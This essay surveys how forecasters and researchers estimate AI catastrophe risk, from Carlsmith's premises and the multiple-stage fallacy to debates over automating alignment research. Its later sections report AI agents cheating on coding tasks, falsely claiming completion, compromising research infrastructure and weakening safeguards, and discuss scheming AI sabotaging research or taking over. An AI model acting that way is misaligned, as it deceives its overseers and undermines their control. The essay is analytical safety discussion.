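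*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low, mainly because people underestimate how closely the stages are linked. The reviewers' answers show one such link. Among the ten who gave figures for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the five who put alignment difficulty at 65% or higher put disempowerment at 76% on average, while the other five put it at 35%. A general outlook probably influences both answers. For instance, someone who expects institutions to ignore warnings will expect them to use unsafe systems and to react too late when those systems cause harm.

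Suppose a reader thinks Kokotajlo and Garfinkel are equally likely to be right. The correct estimate is then the average of their two products, 44% and 0.4%, which is 22%. Averaging their figures for each premise and multiplying the six averages gives 8%, which is too low because each premise that comes true is evidence about the later ones, as with the stages of Trump's campaign. If the first five all came true, Kokotajlo's outlook would be about 80 times as likely as Garfinkel's.

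### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy also paid $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The company Good Judgment recruited 21 of them, 10 of whom it classed as AI experts. They worked alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions as a team, joined by some other superforecasters. Everyone could revise their answers until May 2023.

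| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' medians, September 2022 | Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

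The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. By May 2023 the largest difference was over disempowerment, where his probability was eight times theirs. The disagreement over the last premise is partly about ethics, because that premise depends on how bad a future run by AI would be. Carlsmith changed his view only a little in response.

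In the final round, the median overall estimate of 1% is about five times the 0.2% product of the medians for each premise, while in the first round the overall estimate was only a third of the product. The final-round gap could reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but such gaps can also arise without anyone making a mistake, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the individual products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of the stages in a two-stage event as 20% and 100%, 30% and 30%, and 100% and 20%. The median for each stage is 30%, so the product of the medians is 9%. The three people's own products are 20%, 9% and 20%, so their median is 20%, about twice as high.

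It is safer to compare each forecaster's overall estimate with that same person's premises. The survey asked forecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The public table of their probabilities omits those replies but lists each person's figures from September 2022. Eighteen of the 21 gave answers complete and clear enough to compare. Fourteen gave an overall estimate consistent with their product, three gave a higher one and one gave a lower one.

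Two of the three higher estimates were far above the product, at 15% against 0.4% and 5% against 0.007%. Both match the forecaster's answer on disempowerment alone, so these two forecasters may have misunderstood the last question. The third was 5% against 2.8%, and one estimate was below the product, at 12% against 16%. As with the first group of reviewers, the many matches probably mean that people multiplied their answers to get the overall estimate.

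The superforecasters separately estimated a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, losing control of it will destroy or drastically reduce humanity's prospects by 2200. AGI here means AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. The 6% is six times their 1% estimate, but it assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, which they thought only 40% likely. Without that assumption, the figure falls to 0.4 × 0.06, or 2.4%. The question also allows an extra 130 years for the disaster and does not require any of the six premises. Those differences could account for the rest of the gap, so the 6% does not show how much the stages lowered the estimate.

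### The case for keeping the premises separate

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and agreed that it could apply to his own estimates. He replied that some events do need many conditions, that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better.

In a discussion on the EA Forum, one critic could not think of any great insight that had come from giving probabilities to six steps, and preferred the way the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines one simple argument from many sides. Carlsmith answered that the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also has several steps, including that AI might improve very fast, that one system might then gain a decisive advantage, and that its aims would be hard to control. Bostrom gives the steps no probabilities, so readers have to guess how likely he thinks disaster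 is. Carlsmith said his own aim was more modest, which was to help people say which part of the argument they disagreed with.

The reviewers' estimates for each premise show where they disagree, even when their overall estimates match. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but Wallace gave timelines 10% and damage 95%, while the engineer gave timelines 90% and damage 10%. News of a breakthrough in AI should therefore alarm Wallace much more than the engineer. Thorstad's estimate is tiny almost entirely because he gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his result would have been 0.7%.

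Carlsmith repeated the estimate with three premises to see whether the number of premises affected his answer. He gave 65% to the premise about timelines, 35% to the one about alignment difficulty, and 20% to the systems then disempowering humanity in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. The 20% replaces three of the original premises, whose product was 25%. If splitting the argument into more premises had made his answer too low, this single estimate should have been higher than 25%. He also rewrote the argument as a forecast that humanity would be fine, and got about 95%.

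Carlsmith did not think these checks proved much, since he had grown used to his six premises before he tried the alternatives. A better test would use someone who had never seen the longer version. He also thought it might be worth splitting the argument further, in case some premises contained hidden conditions, but he did not try this.

### The typical risk and the average risk

The health economist Alex Bates accepted Carlsmith's premises but objected to using a single figure for each. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, he argued that when people are very unsure about the factors, the product is usually much lower than its average. One low probability keeps the product low, however high the others are. For example, four premises at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% multiply to about 1.3%.

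Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their own probabilities. He changed the question by asking them to assume that someone invents AGI and by setting no deadline for the catastrophe. He also added a premise to exclude disasters that people cause by deliberately giving AGI a catastrophic task. The average answers for the separate premises multiplied to 18.7%, while the average answer to a direct question about the whole risk was 23.2%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

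Gaps like these can arise without the multiple-stage fallacy, because pessimists tend to be pessimistic about several premises at once. For Carlsmith and the nine reviewers who gave all six figures, multiplying the average probability for each premise gives 5.6%, while multiplying each person's own six probabilities and then averaging the ten products gives 10.6%. Both results use only the probabilities people gave for the premises, so the difference cannot come from reluctance to believe the product.

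Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each premise, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product. The ordinary average was much higher, perhaps around 15%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, although in some possible worlds it is terrifying.

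He took this method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. The average number of civilisations can be a poor guide to the chance that there are any. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

The comparison is less apt for AI, because the result of each of Bates's calculations is already a probability. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 25%, the geometric mean is 5%, but the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25%, or 13%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the 13%. Bates acknowledged that people could dispute whether 1.6% was the right figure for a bet. His distribution better supports his recommendation to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, because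 learning whether it is 1% or 25% would change what a government should do.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extremely low answers. For Carlsmith and the same nine reviewers it is 1.4%, but it rises to 4.7% without Thorstad, who was nearly certain that there is no danger. Leaving him out raises the ordinary average only from 10.6% to 11.8%.

Bates acknowledged that the survey measures what a group of people believe, and that they may all be wrong in the same direction. He also called the method "incredibly brittle" when the premises are correlated, because it picks the answer for each premise separately. This affects the ordinary average and the share of results below 3%, but not the 1.6%, because the geometric mean of the products is the same however the answers are paired. If pessimistic answers tend to go together, as they do among Carlsmith's reviewers, the ordinary average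 should be higher than he found.

He also checked whether the number of premises caused his result. When he merged some of them to leave four, very low results became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. When he varied each of Carlsmith's figures by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's own, so the skew comes from large disagreements about the premises.

Another weakness is that the model considers only one AGI, even though people who contained the first dangerous system might fail to contain the next. If ten such systems each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 15%. If either all ten or none would cause a catastrophe, for example because they shared a training method, the chance would still be 1.6%.

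## Is it survival or disaster that needs many things to go right?

Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the outcome that needs several conditions, so each doubtful premise lowered his estimate of the risk. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues the reverse, that humanity survives only if many separate things go right. He puts the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people alive today above 90%.

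### Soares's conditions for survival

People kept telling Soares that, on his view, catastrophe seemed to depend on a narrow set of conditions. He answered with a rough list of things that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

- **The world.** There must be some way of using early AGI that would stop anyone from destroying the world. A leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation must have time to build, align and use its system, which probably means that it has no rival for several years or that all its rivals are cautious and friendly. No government may get in the way.
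- **The research.** Alignment researchers must have a central part in how AGI is built. They must see every lethal problem coming early enough to solve it, and their approach must be productive. The problems must not need many years of work in sequence, unless the researchers have those years. Much of the work must be possible before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off using a misaligned one.
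- **The organisation.** The first team with AGI must care about alignment in the right way. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must notice warning signs. The team must not split up, leak the technology or leak the insights behind it.

That makes 15 conditions, so the probability of survival can be below 10% even if each condition is likely to hold. If each had an 85% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all 15 would hold about 9% of the time. Soares gives no figures for the individual conditions. He also says that some could compensate for others, so a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team. And humanity might avoid the alignment problem, for example by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. He leaves out deliberate misuse, which he thinks a world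 that met all these conditions could probably handle.

A commenter called titotal noticed that Soares's list depends on a premise he neither states nor argues for, that a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. If such a system had a 20% chance of failing, misalignment could make ruin at most 80% likely, however many of the conditions went unmet. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, so machines could probably do far better at science. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. He called this a strong hint but admitted that it proves nothing about sciences that depend on physical experiments.

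### One cause behind the whole list

Soares had warned people about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he expected readers to accuse him of committing it in reverse, with stages that lead to survival instead of disaster.

Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated. A civilisation that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He attributes the correlation to humanity's general competence, which he thinks is low. His evidence is the US government's response to COVID-19, in which federal agencies blocked private testing and seized protective equipment that states had bought.

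Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will handle AGI competently, in which case each of the 15 conditions has a 98% chance of holding. Otherwise, each has a 50% chance. Overall, each condition then has a 55% chance of holding. Multiplying those 15 probabilities together gives a survival chance of about 0.01%, but the correct figure is about 7%, almost all of it from the competent case.

| Chance that humanity is competent about AGI | Survival with 15 conditions | Survival with 30 conditions |
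|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 37% | 27% |

Doubling the length of the list changes the estimated risk much less than changing the estimate of competence. Soares similarly says that no number of extra problems can push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence. He answers the charge well, but his answer also means that the list matters less than it appears to. A reader who accepts all 15 conditions but considers governments and AI companies more competent than Soares does can reasonably estimate a much lower risk.

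People have interpreted the evidence about competence in different ways. Richard Ngo said during the same pandemic that it had made him slightly more optimistic about AI risk, because several countries were coping well, democracies had proved willing to shut down their economies, and food supplies had held up better than he expected. Soares also thought it wishful to expect that a frightening incident with AI would wake people up. The blogger Liam Robins has since moved away from that view. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published in 2026, he points to incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to how companies and officials then became interested in preventing more. He still gives developers only a 30% chance of spotting and stopping a rogue superintelligence in time.

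Soares thinks other people are more hopeful because engineers, who know that the technical side is in a poor state, imagine that the policy people have things under control, while policy people imagine the reverse. If he is right, an estimate that combines many specialists' views of one another's fields would be too optimistic. His argument could be weaker, though, if specialists exaggerate the difficulties they see every day.

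### Counting the routes to disaster

One reply to Soares argued that the probabilities of the separate conditions matter more than whether ruin is called disjunctive, and that several of his conditions are nearly certain. It put the probability that a workable strategy exists at more than 95% if the other conditions hold, and noted that alignment researchers already work inside the leading companies.

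The same reply proposed a different division, in which disaster from any one AGI project needs several conditions but humanity has to get through every project. For the first AGI it gave these estimates, each assuming the ones before it:

- 35% that the system has goals that would give it a reason to seize power if they were the wrong ones
- 25% that its developers fail to align it
- 75% that it gets access to resources in the outside world
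- 80% that it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe

These multiply to about 5%. The writer put the total risk from all projects at roughly 25%, which is what five independent projects of that kind would produce. He expected many more than five projects, but he also expected methods to become safer over time and the projects' outcomes to be closely linked. On this account, Carlsmith is describing a single chain of events, while Soares is describing a long series of chances for that chain to happen.

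Another writer described a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. If there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 5%, the chance that at least one occurs is 40%. Guessing 10% for each raises the answer to 65%. The error grows if the routes overlap, for example because they all depend on governments failing to react.

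This error is harder to catch than Silver's because people rarely add up the probabilities. They say that the case for disaster is disjunctive and leave the reader to assume the total is large.

Ngo suggested a way to check for overlap while arguing with Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk who had collected about thirty arguments for concern. He asked how convincing each argument would be to somebody who already knew that the others were false. In particular, he asked whether the arguments would still worry Dai if AI never improved explosively fast and never developed a hidden drive for influence. Ngo suspected that a few well-developed arguments were making the rest seem more credible.

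His question corresponds to the correct formula. For several routes, the chance that none happens is:

P(none) = P(not A) × P(not B given not A) × P(not C given neither A nor B) × …

If the first of five routes has a 20% chance of succeeding, and each of the others has only a 5% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that at least one succeeds is 35%. It would be 67% if the five routes were independent and each had a 20% chance.

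Dai replied that he had written many of his arguments for exactly the situation Ngo described, and Ngo withdrew the question. But Ngo still objected that hardly any of the thirty had received even one blog post of serious criticism. He thought that most arguments about the future are wrong, and that anyone who proposes a way for the world to end must show that it is plausible. Dai thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He compared Ngo's position to that of someone before the nuclear age who expected no new weapon to threaten the world, since nobody wants devastation, and who worried only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere, because that was the only danger anyone had studied. Passing Ngo's test therefore shows that the arguments are separate, but not how strong each one is.

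### Avoiding catastrophe or reaching safety

Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought the form of the question had lowered people's answers. He wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a position in which catastrophe had become extremely unlikely, much as players of strategy board games often think about "win conditions", positions from which they are very likely to win. For instance, governments might slow the growth of AI and use safe systems to police dangerous ones while alignment research caught up.

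He gave two reasons for expecting a difference. First, readers who ask whether catastrophe will happen tend to picture a particular AI system and judge whether it would take over, while those who ask about lasting safety have to consider everyone who might ever build such a system. Second, if safety is hard to reach, some of Carlsmith's premises deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give.

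Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody uses AI that would take power. But he thought asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, including misuse of well-behaved AI, disappointing futures without any disaster, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that the broader question would make the project harder. He estimated a 35 to 40% chance of any catastrophe caused by AI, a little above his 30% for Carlsmith's six premises.

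Part of the difference comes from the deadline. Carlsmith asked about catastrophe by 2070, and a world that has avoided disaster until then may still be in danger afterwards. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe by 2070 a 10% chance and lasting safety by 2070 a 30% chance. The remaining 60% is for a world that is still at risk. A forecaster who estimates only the chance of catastrophe may treat that 60% as safe, and one who estimates only the chance of lasting safety may treat it as lost. Asking both questions avoids these errors, which is a good reason to add Lifland's suggestion to Carlsmith's method.

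### Five ways to survive

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. Where Soares had listed things that must all go right, Adelstein listed five developments, any one of which would prevent disaster. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly organise the subject around "survival stories". In one, AI becomes extremely powerful but spares humanity because people have given it the right values.

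| Way to survive | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that humanity is still in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly today's training methods turn out to be enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI does something alarming and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

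Adelstein's main reason for optimism is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour that its trainers like, has so far produced friendly models. He also expects researchers to read the reasoning that models write down before they answer, to test models in staged situations and to use AI to help. On shutting AI down, he notes that a single accident, at Chernobyl, turned many people against nuclear power. He lowered the last figure from 30% after learning that advanced models might soon run on an ordinary computer, which raised his total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

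He does not find 2.6% reassuring, and compares it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. He gives perhaps another 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as people misusing it. That is about three times the 2.6% he calculated in stages.

Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. His estimates already assume that the earlier ways to survive have failed. He also thinks his steps differ from Silver's, because Trump was likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, while misaligned AI that has set off no alarms might still be unable to kill everyone. He noted that people also make the opposite mistake, committing the conjunction fallacy and failing to multiply when they should. He considered adding a chance that humanity survives for some reason he had not thought of, but left it out, which made his estimate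 of the risk higher.

Yudkowsky has argued that unknown factors should make people more worried, because even if a calculation that a rocket will fail turns out to be wrong, the rocket is still unlikely to fly perfectly. Adelstein answers that this is true of detailed engineering calculations, but that someone with a general argument that spaceflight is impossible should seriously doubt it. Which comparison fits depends on whether survival resembles a rocket, in which every part must work, and the two sides dispute this.

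### Harms's reply

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered early in 2026 with *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepts that reasoning in stages can be useful, but he thinks a person can say "given the earlier steps" without having imagined those steps coming true.

His best example concerns the two steps about alignment. The third step applies only if ordinary training has already failed. Yet Harms found that Adelstein's reasons for optimism at that step included directing a model's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, methods that would already have failed at the second step. Harms would merge the two steps into a single 91% chance that alignment succeeds, since two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%. The total stays the same, but 91% looks much bolder than two separate estimates of 70%. A reader who puts the chance of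 alignment succeeding at no more than 70% overall gets a total of at least 8.6%.

A simple model shows how much the link between the steps could matter. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy and a 25% chance that it is hard, and that each of the two approaches has a 90% chance of working if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each approach then has a 70% chance on its own, as in Adelstein's estimate. But if the first fails, alignment is probably hard, and the second has only a 30% chance of working. With his other figures unchanged, the risk rises from 2.6% to 6%. Adelstein could reply that his second 70% already allows for this. But he must then think that either approach has a good chance even if the other has failed, which is hard to believe because his reasons overlap.

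Harms also rejects Adelstein's remark that someone could take "the outside view" at each step, which means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, without going into its details. Harms imagines a person who splits the next hundred years of living with superintelligence into one-year stages. Knowing nothing about 2093, the person gives survival in that year a 99% chance, and does the same for every other year. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 0.99^100, or 37%, which makes doom 63% likely. At 99.9% per year, doom would be about 10% likely, and nobody's intuitions about 2093 are precise enough to choose between 99% and 99.9%. Moderate figures exaggerate the danger in this example because the chain leads to survival, but they understate it in Adelstein's chain, which leads to doom. He imagines a cautious person giving each of his five steps 50%, which makes doom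 only 3% likely.

The chain also omits some routes to disaster. Harms mentions misuse, although he acknowledges that Adelstein counted it separately. A single hostile AI might hold the world hostage even if most systems were safe. Competition might also push people to hand over one decision after another until they lose control, without AI ever seizing power.

Two papers show how to include such routes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two chains together:

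p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ the chance that it is misaligned. The last term, p₄, covers AI that is well aligned but does not accept correction from people. If p₁ is 90%, p₂ is 50% and the other two are 20%, the first chain alone gives 9% and both chains together give 16%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more broadly separates permanent losses that involve a specified catastrophe from those that do not, such as gradual disempowerment. Neither formula shows how likely the extra routes are, but both include them in the total.

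Harms's criticism of the fourth step is less convincing. He says that for an alarming incident to save humanity, the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must band together, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less for good. Using a calculation from Adelstein's review, he notes that if each of five such steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all succeed is only about one in three. But he has just been attacking this method of multiplying steps together. A world that notices the danger and unites against it is more likely than usual to win and keep a ban in place, so the later steps should get higher probabilities than the earlier ones. One commenter on the post also pointed out that if doom needs many conditions, there are many ways to avoid it. Even if Harms's one in three replaces the 60%, the total risk rises only to 4.4%.

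On the second step, Harms had criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback, a particular technique that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. A commenter pointed out that Adelstein was probably using the name for current alignment methods in general, and Harms admitted that much of his argument there might also fail as a result.

### Which disagreement matters most

Changing one of Adelstein's figures at a time shows how far each dispute could move his total.

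| Way to survive | Total if its chance of working is halved | Total if it cannot work at all |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Today's methods are enough | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| Better alignment methods | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| Shutdown after an alarming incident | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| All five | 25% | 100% |

The two alignment steps affect the risk most. Ruling out escape at either one leaves the risk below 9%, and ruling it out at both raises the risk to 29%. No single disagreement can take a reader from Adelstein's position to near-certain doom, but halving all five chances of escape multiplies the risk by almost ten. Small differences in general outlook, applied to every step, therefore change the estimate more than a large disagreement about one step.

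As the table also shows, most of Soares's 15 conditions describe what alignment needs to succeed, which is only one part of Adelstein's list. If Soares is right that alignment has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, then with Adelstein's figures for the other three ways to survive, the risk would be at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 26%. To get above 90%, Soares also needs it to be very likely that somebody builds AGI, that no incident stops it, and that it can defeat humanity. The missing premise that titotal identified is one of these.

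Harms argues that the first and fourth ways should not count against the book at all, because its claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and MIRI hopes for a worldwide ban. He would use only two stages: people might not build it, perhaps because of an alarming incident, and it might turn out fine if they do. He considers anyone who gives doom less than 5% if superintelligence is built overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's figure is 2.9% with shutdown included, but if nobody bans AI or shuts it down, his remaining figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. That is above Harms's 5% threshold, though still very far from the book's thesis.

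Commenters disputed whether Adelstein's 2.6% estimate is unusual. Harms had called him more confident of a good outcome than the average expert, and one reader replied that the typical answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 5%. Adelstein admits that several people he respects give figures of 10 to 33%. He thinks his total would still be low if he allowed for uncertainty about each step. But averaging opinions step by step gives too low a total when pessimists are pessimistic about every step, as happened among Carlsmith's reviewers. If Adelstein thought there was a 10% chance that someone at 33% was right, and otherwise kept his own estimate, his total would be 5.7%.

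The argument continued in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at 50%. According to Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), Shapira raised the multiple-stage objection again and the answer did not persuade him, but he and his guest agreed that a global pause might become necessary.

Shapira lists eleven claims, any one of which would be a reason to reject doom. Robins used this list for his estimate. Doom requires all eleven claims to be false, but Robins still calculated a 42% probability of doom because he thought several of them had almost no chance of being true. For example, he gave 1% to the claim that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence. His figures average about 92% for each step towards doom, compared with 48% for Adelstein's, so his chain gives a risk 16 times as high despite having more than twice as many steps.

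A year earlier, Robins's answers to the eleven claims had multiplied to 37.5%. His overall estimate rose much more, from 3.4% to 17.4%, because he changed how he adjusted the product. He had previously cut it by more than a factor of ten, partly because past predictions of the end of the world had failed and because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. He now gives 40% of the weight to his own calculation and 60% to the superforecasters, whose typical estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. With the old discount, his new answers would have raised the total only to about 4%.

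## A safety plan that is a chain: having AI do the alignment research

Adelstein is optimistic about finding better alignment methods in time partly because AI could help look for them. Some researchers want to go further and have AI systems do most of the work of making later, more powerful systems safe. This plan is conjunctive, because it succeeds fully only if several assumptions all hold. Carlsmith argued for it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* in April 2025, seven months before he joined Anthropic.

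### What supporters propose

Carlsmith expects that making a superintelligent AI safe could take a huge amount of difficult work, with little time to do it. If AI speeds up research on AI capabilities while safety research still depends on a small number of people, safety will fall behind. He therefore wants developers to aim first for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Jan Leike called this an "alignment MVP", after the software term "minimum viable product".

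He thinks this is the better target even for people who believe that humans could solve the whole problem unaided. Building such a system is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could build this system first and use it to speed up the remaining work. It may also be possible to build such a system when people can't build a safe superintelligence directly. The plan does not require people to hand the work over completely, so they could keep supervising it.

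Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments can check, such as testing whether training a model not to write down bad intentions removes its bad behaviour or only hides it. Theories about how agents behave and overall arguments that a system is safe are harder to judge, because nobody can test them before having to rely on them. He hopes that a large amount of AI-run experimental work would improve the methods for judging such research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help.

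OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) commits the company to a similar plan. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work on both alignment and capabilities under human supervision. It admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told the magazine that the companies fear humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

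The plan needs at least five things to be true:

- AI becomes good enough at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.
- It does not deliberately do bad work.
- People can tell good results from bad ones.
- There is enough time to do the research.
- Developers act on the results.

Carlsmith thinks humanity has "a real shot" at making the plan work, but he also finds it worryingly plausible that it will fail because of sabotage, evaluation problems, or a lack of time and other resources.

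### Research ability and danger

AI already does a lot of research work inside the companies that build it. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

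Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that the increase since March may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers hand over, as well as changes in ability. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced in the September figures.

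*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Each model designed experiments for eight problems in AI research, including selecting training data and protecting a model against hostile prompts. The same separate coding model always carried them out. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

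The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed about 43% as much computing time to reach the same score. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months.

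These problems were easy to score, unlike much of alignment research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by about half. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and no human expert tried them with the rule hidden, so people might have done worse too. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component new to the research literature. But the experts' submissions contained none either, so this does not show that models are less inventive than people.

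Carlsmith argues that somebody would probably have an AI capable of expert alignment research for at least some time before losing control. An AI that could take control from humanity could probably also do that research, and would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for itself.

Lesser dangers have already arrived, however. In July 2026, around the time of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, 19 months before its target date for an automated researcher. Hacking is far short of taking over the world, but developers have to restrict a system with such abilities, which makes it less useful for research.

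### Deliberately bad work

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a scheming system as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming AI that does alignment research could plant errors in its work or withhold good ideas. In 2025 Carlsmith thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and he expected AI able to automate research to be similar to them if it arrived soon. He also argued that an AI doing one small part of alignment research may not need long-term goals of its own, even though the field has a long-term goal.

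Some critics think this link is bound to fail. Carlsmith has sometimes met the view that any AI capable of serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default, because such work requires long-term planning and an AI that can do it will start to reflect on what it really wants. People can partly test this view. It becomes less likely each time an honest AI does more of a scientist's job, although its supporters can reply that scheming starts at a still higher level of ability.

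Another critic, whose position Carlsmith restates in a reply, objects to training AI on human approval. The critic grants that this works for many tasks, but nobody can give an AI a negative reward after it has taken over, which is the alignment failure that matters most. An AI trained this way would do work that looks good until it could get more reward by seizing control. If the critic is right, success at ordinary research tasks is little evidence that this link holds.

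Current models sometimes cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29% of the time. In TasteVal, by contrast, an AI auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn partly attribute this to prompts and tasks they designed to discourage cheating.

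Cheating to get a better score is different from scheming, but it can also ruin research. EconoTimes mentions an October report in which OpenAI said two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The incident does not prove a hidden aim, since an agent might do this simply because a safeguard is in its way, but the safeguards were weaker whatever the reason.

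### Telling good research from bad

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case against the third assumption. They argue that even if no AI is scheming, the plan could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong assessment that the next system is safe. Researchers cannot put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to test substitutes, such as its honesty in staged situations. People must then judge how well those results predict its behaviour in real use, and such judgements are often flawed.

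They expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but in alignment research a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds them.

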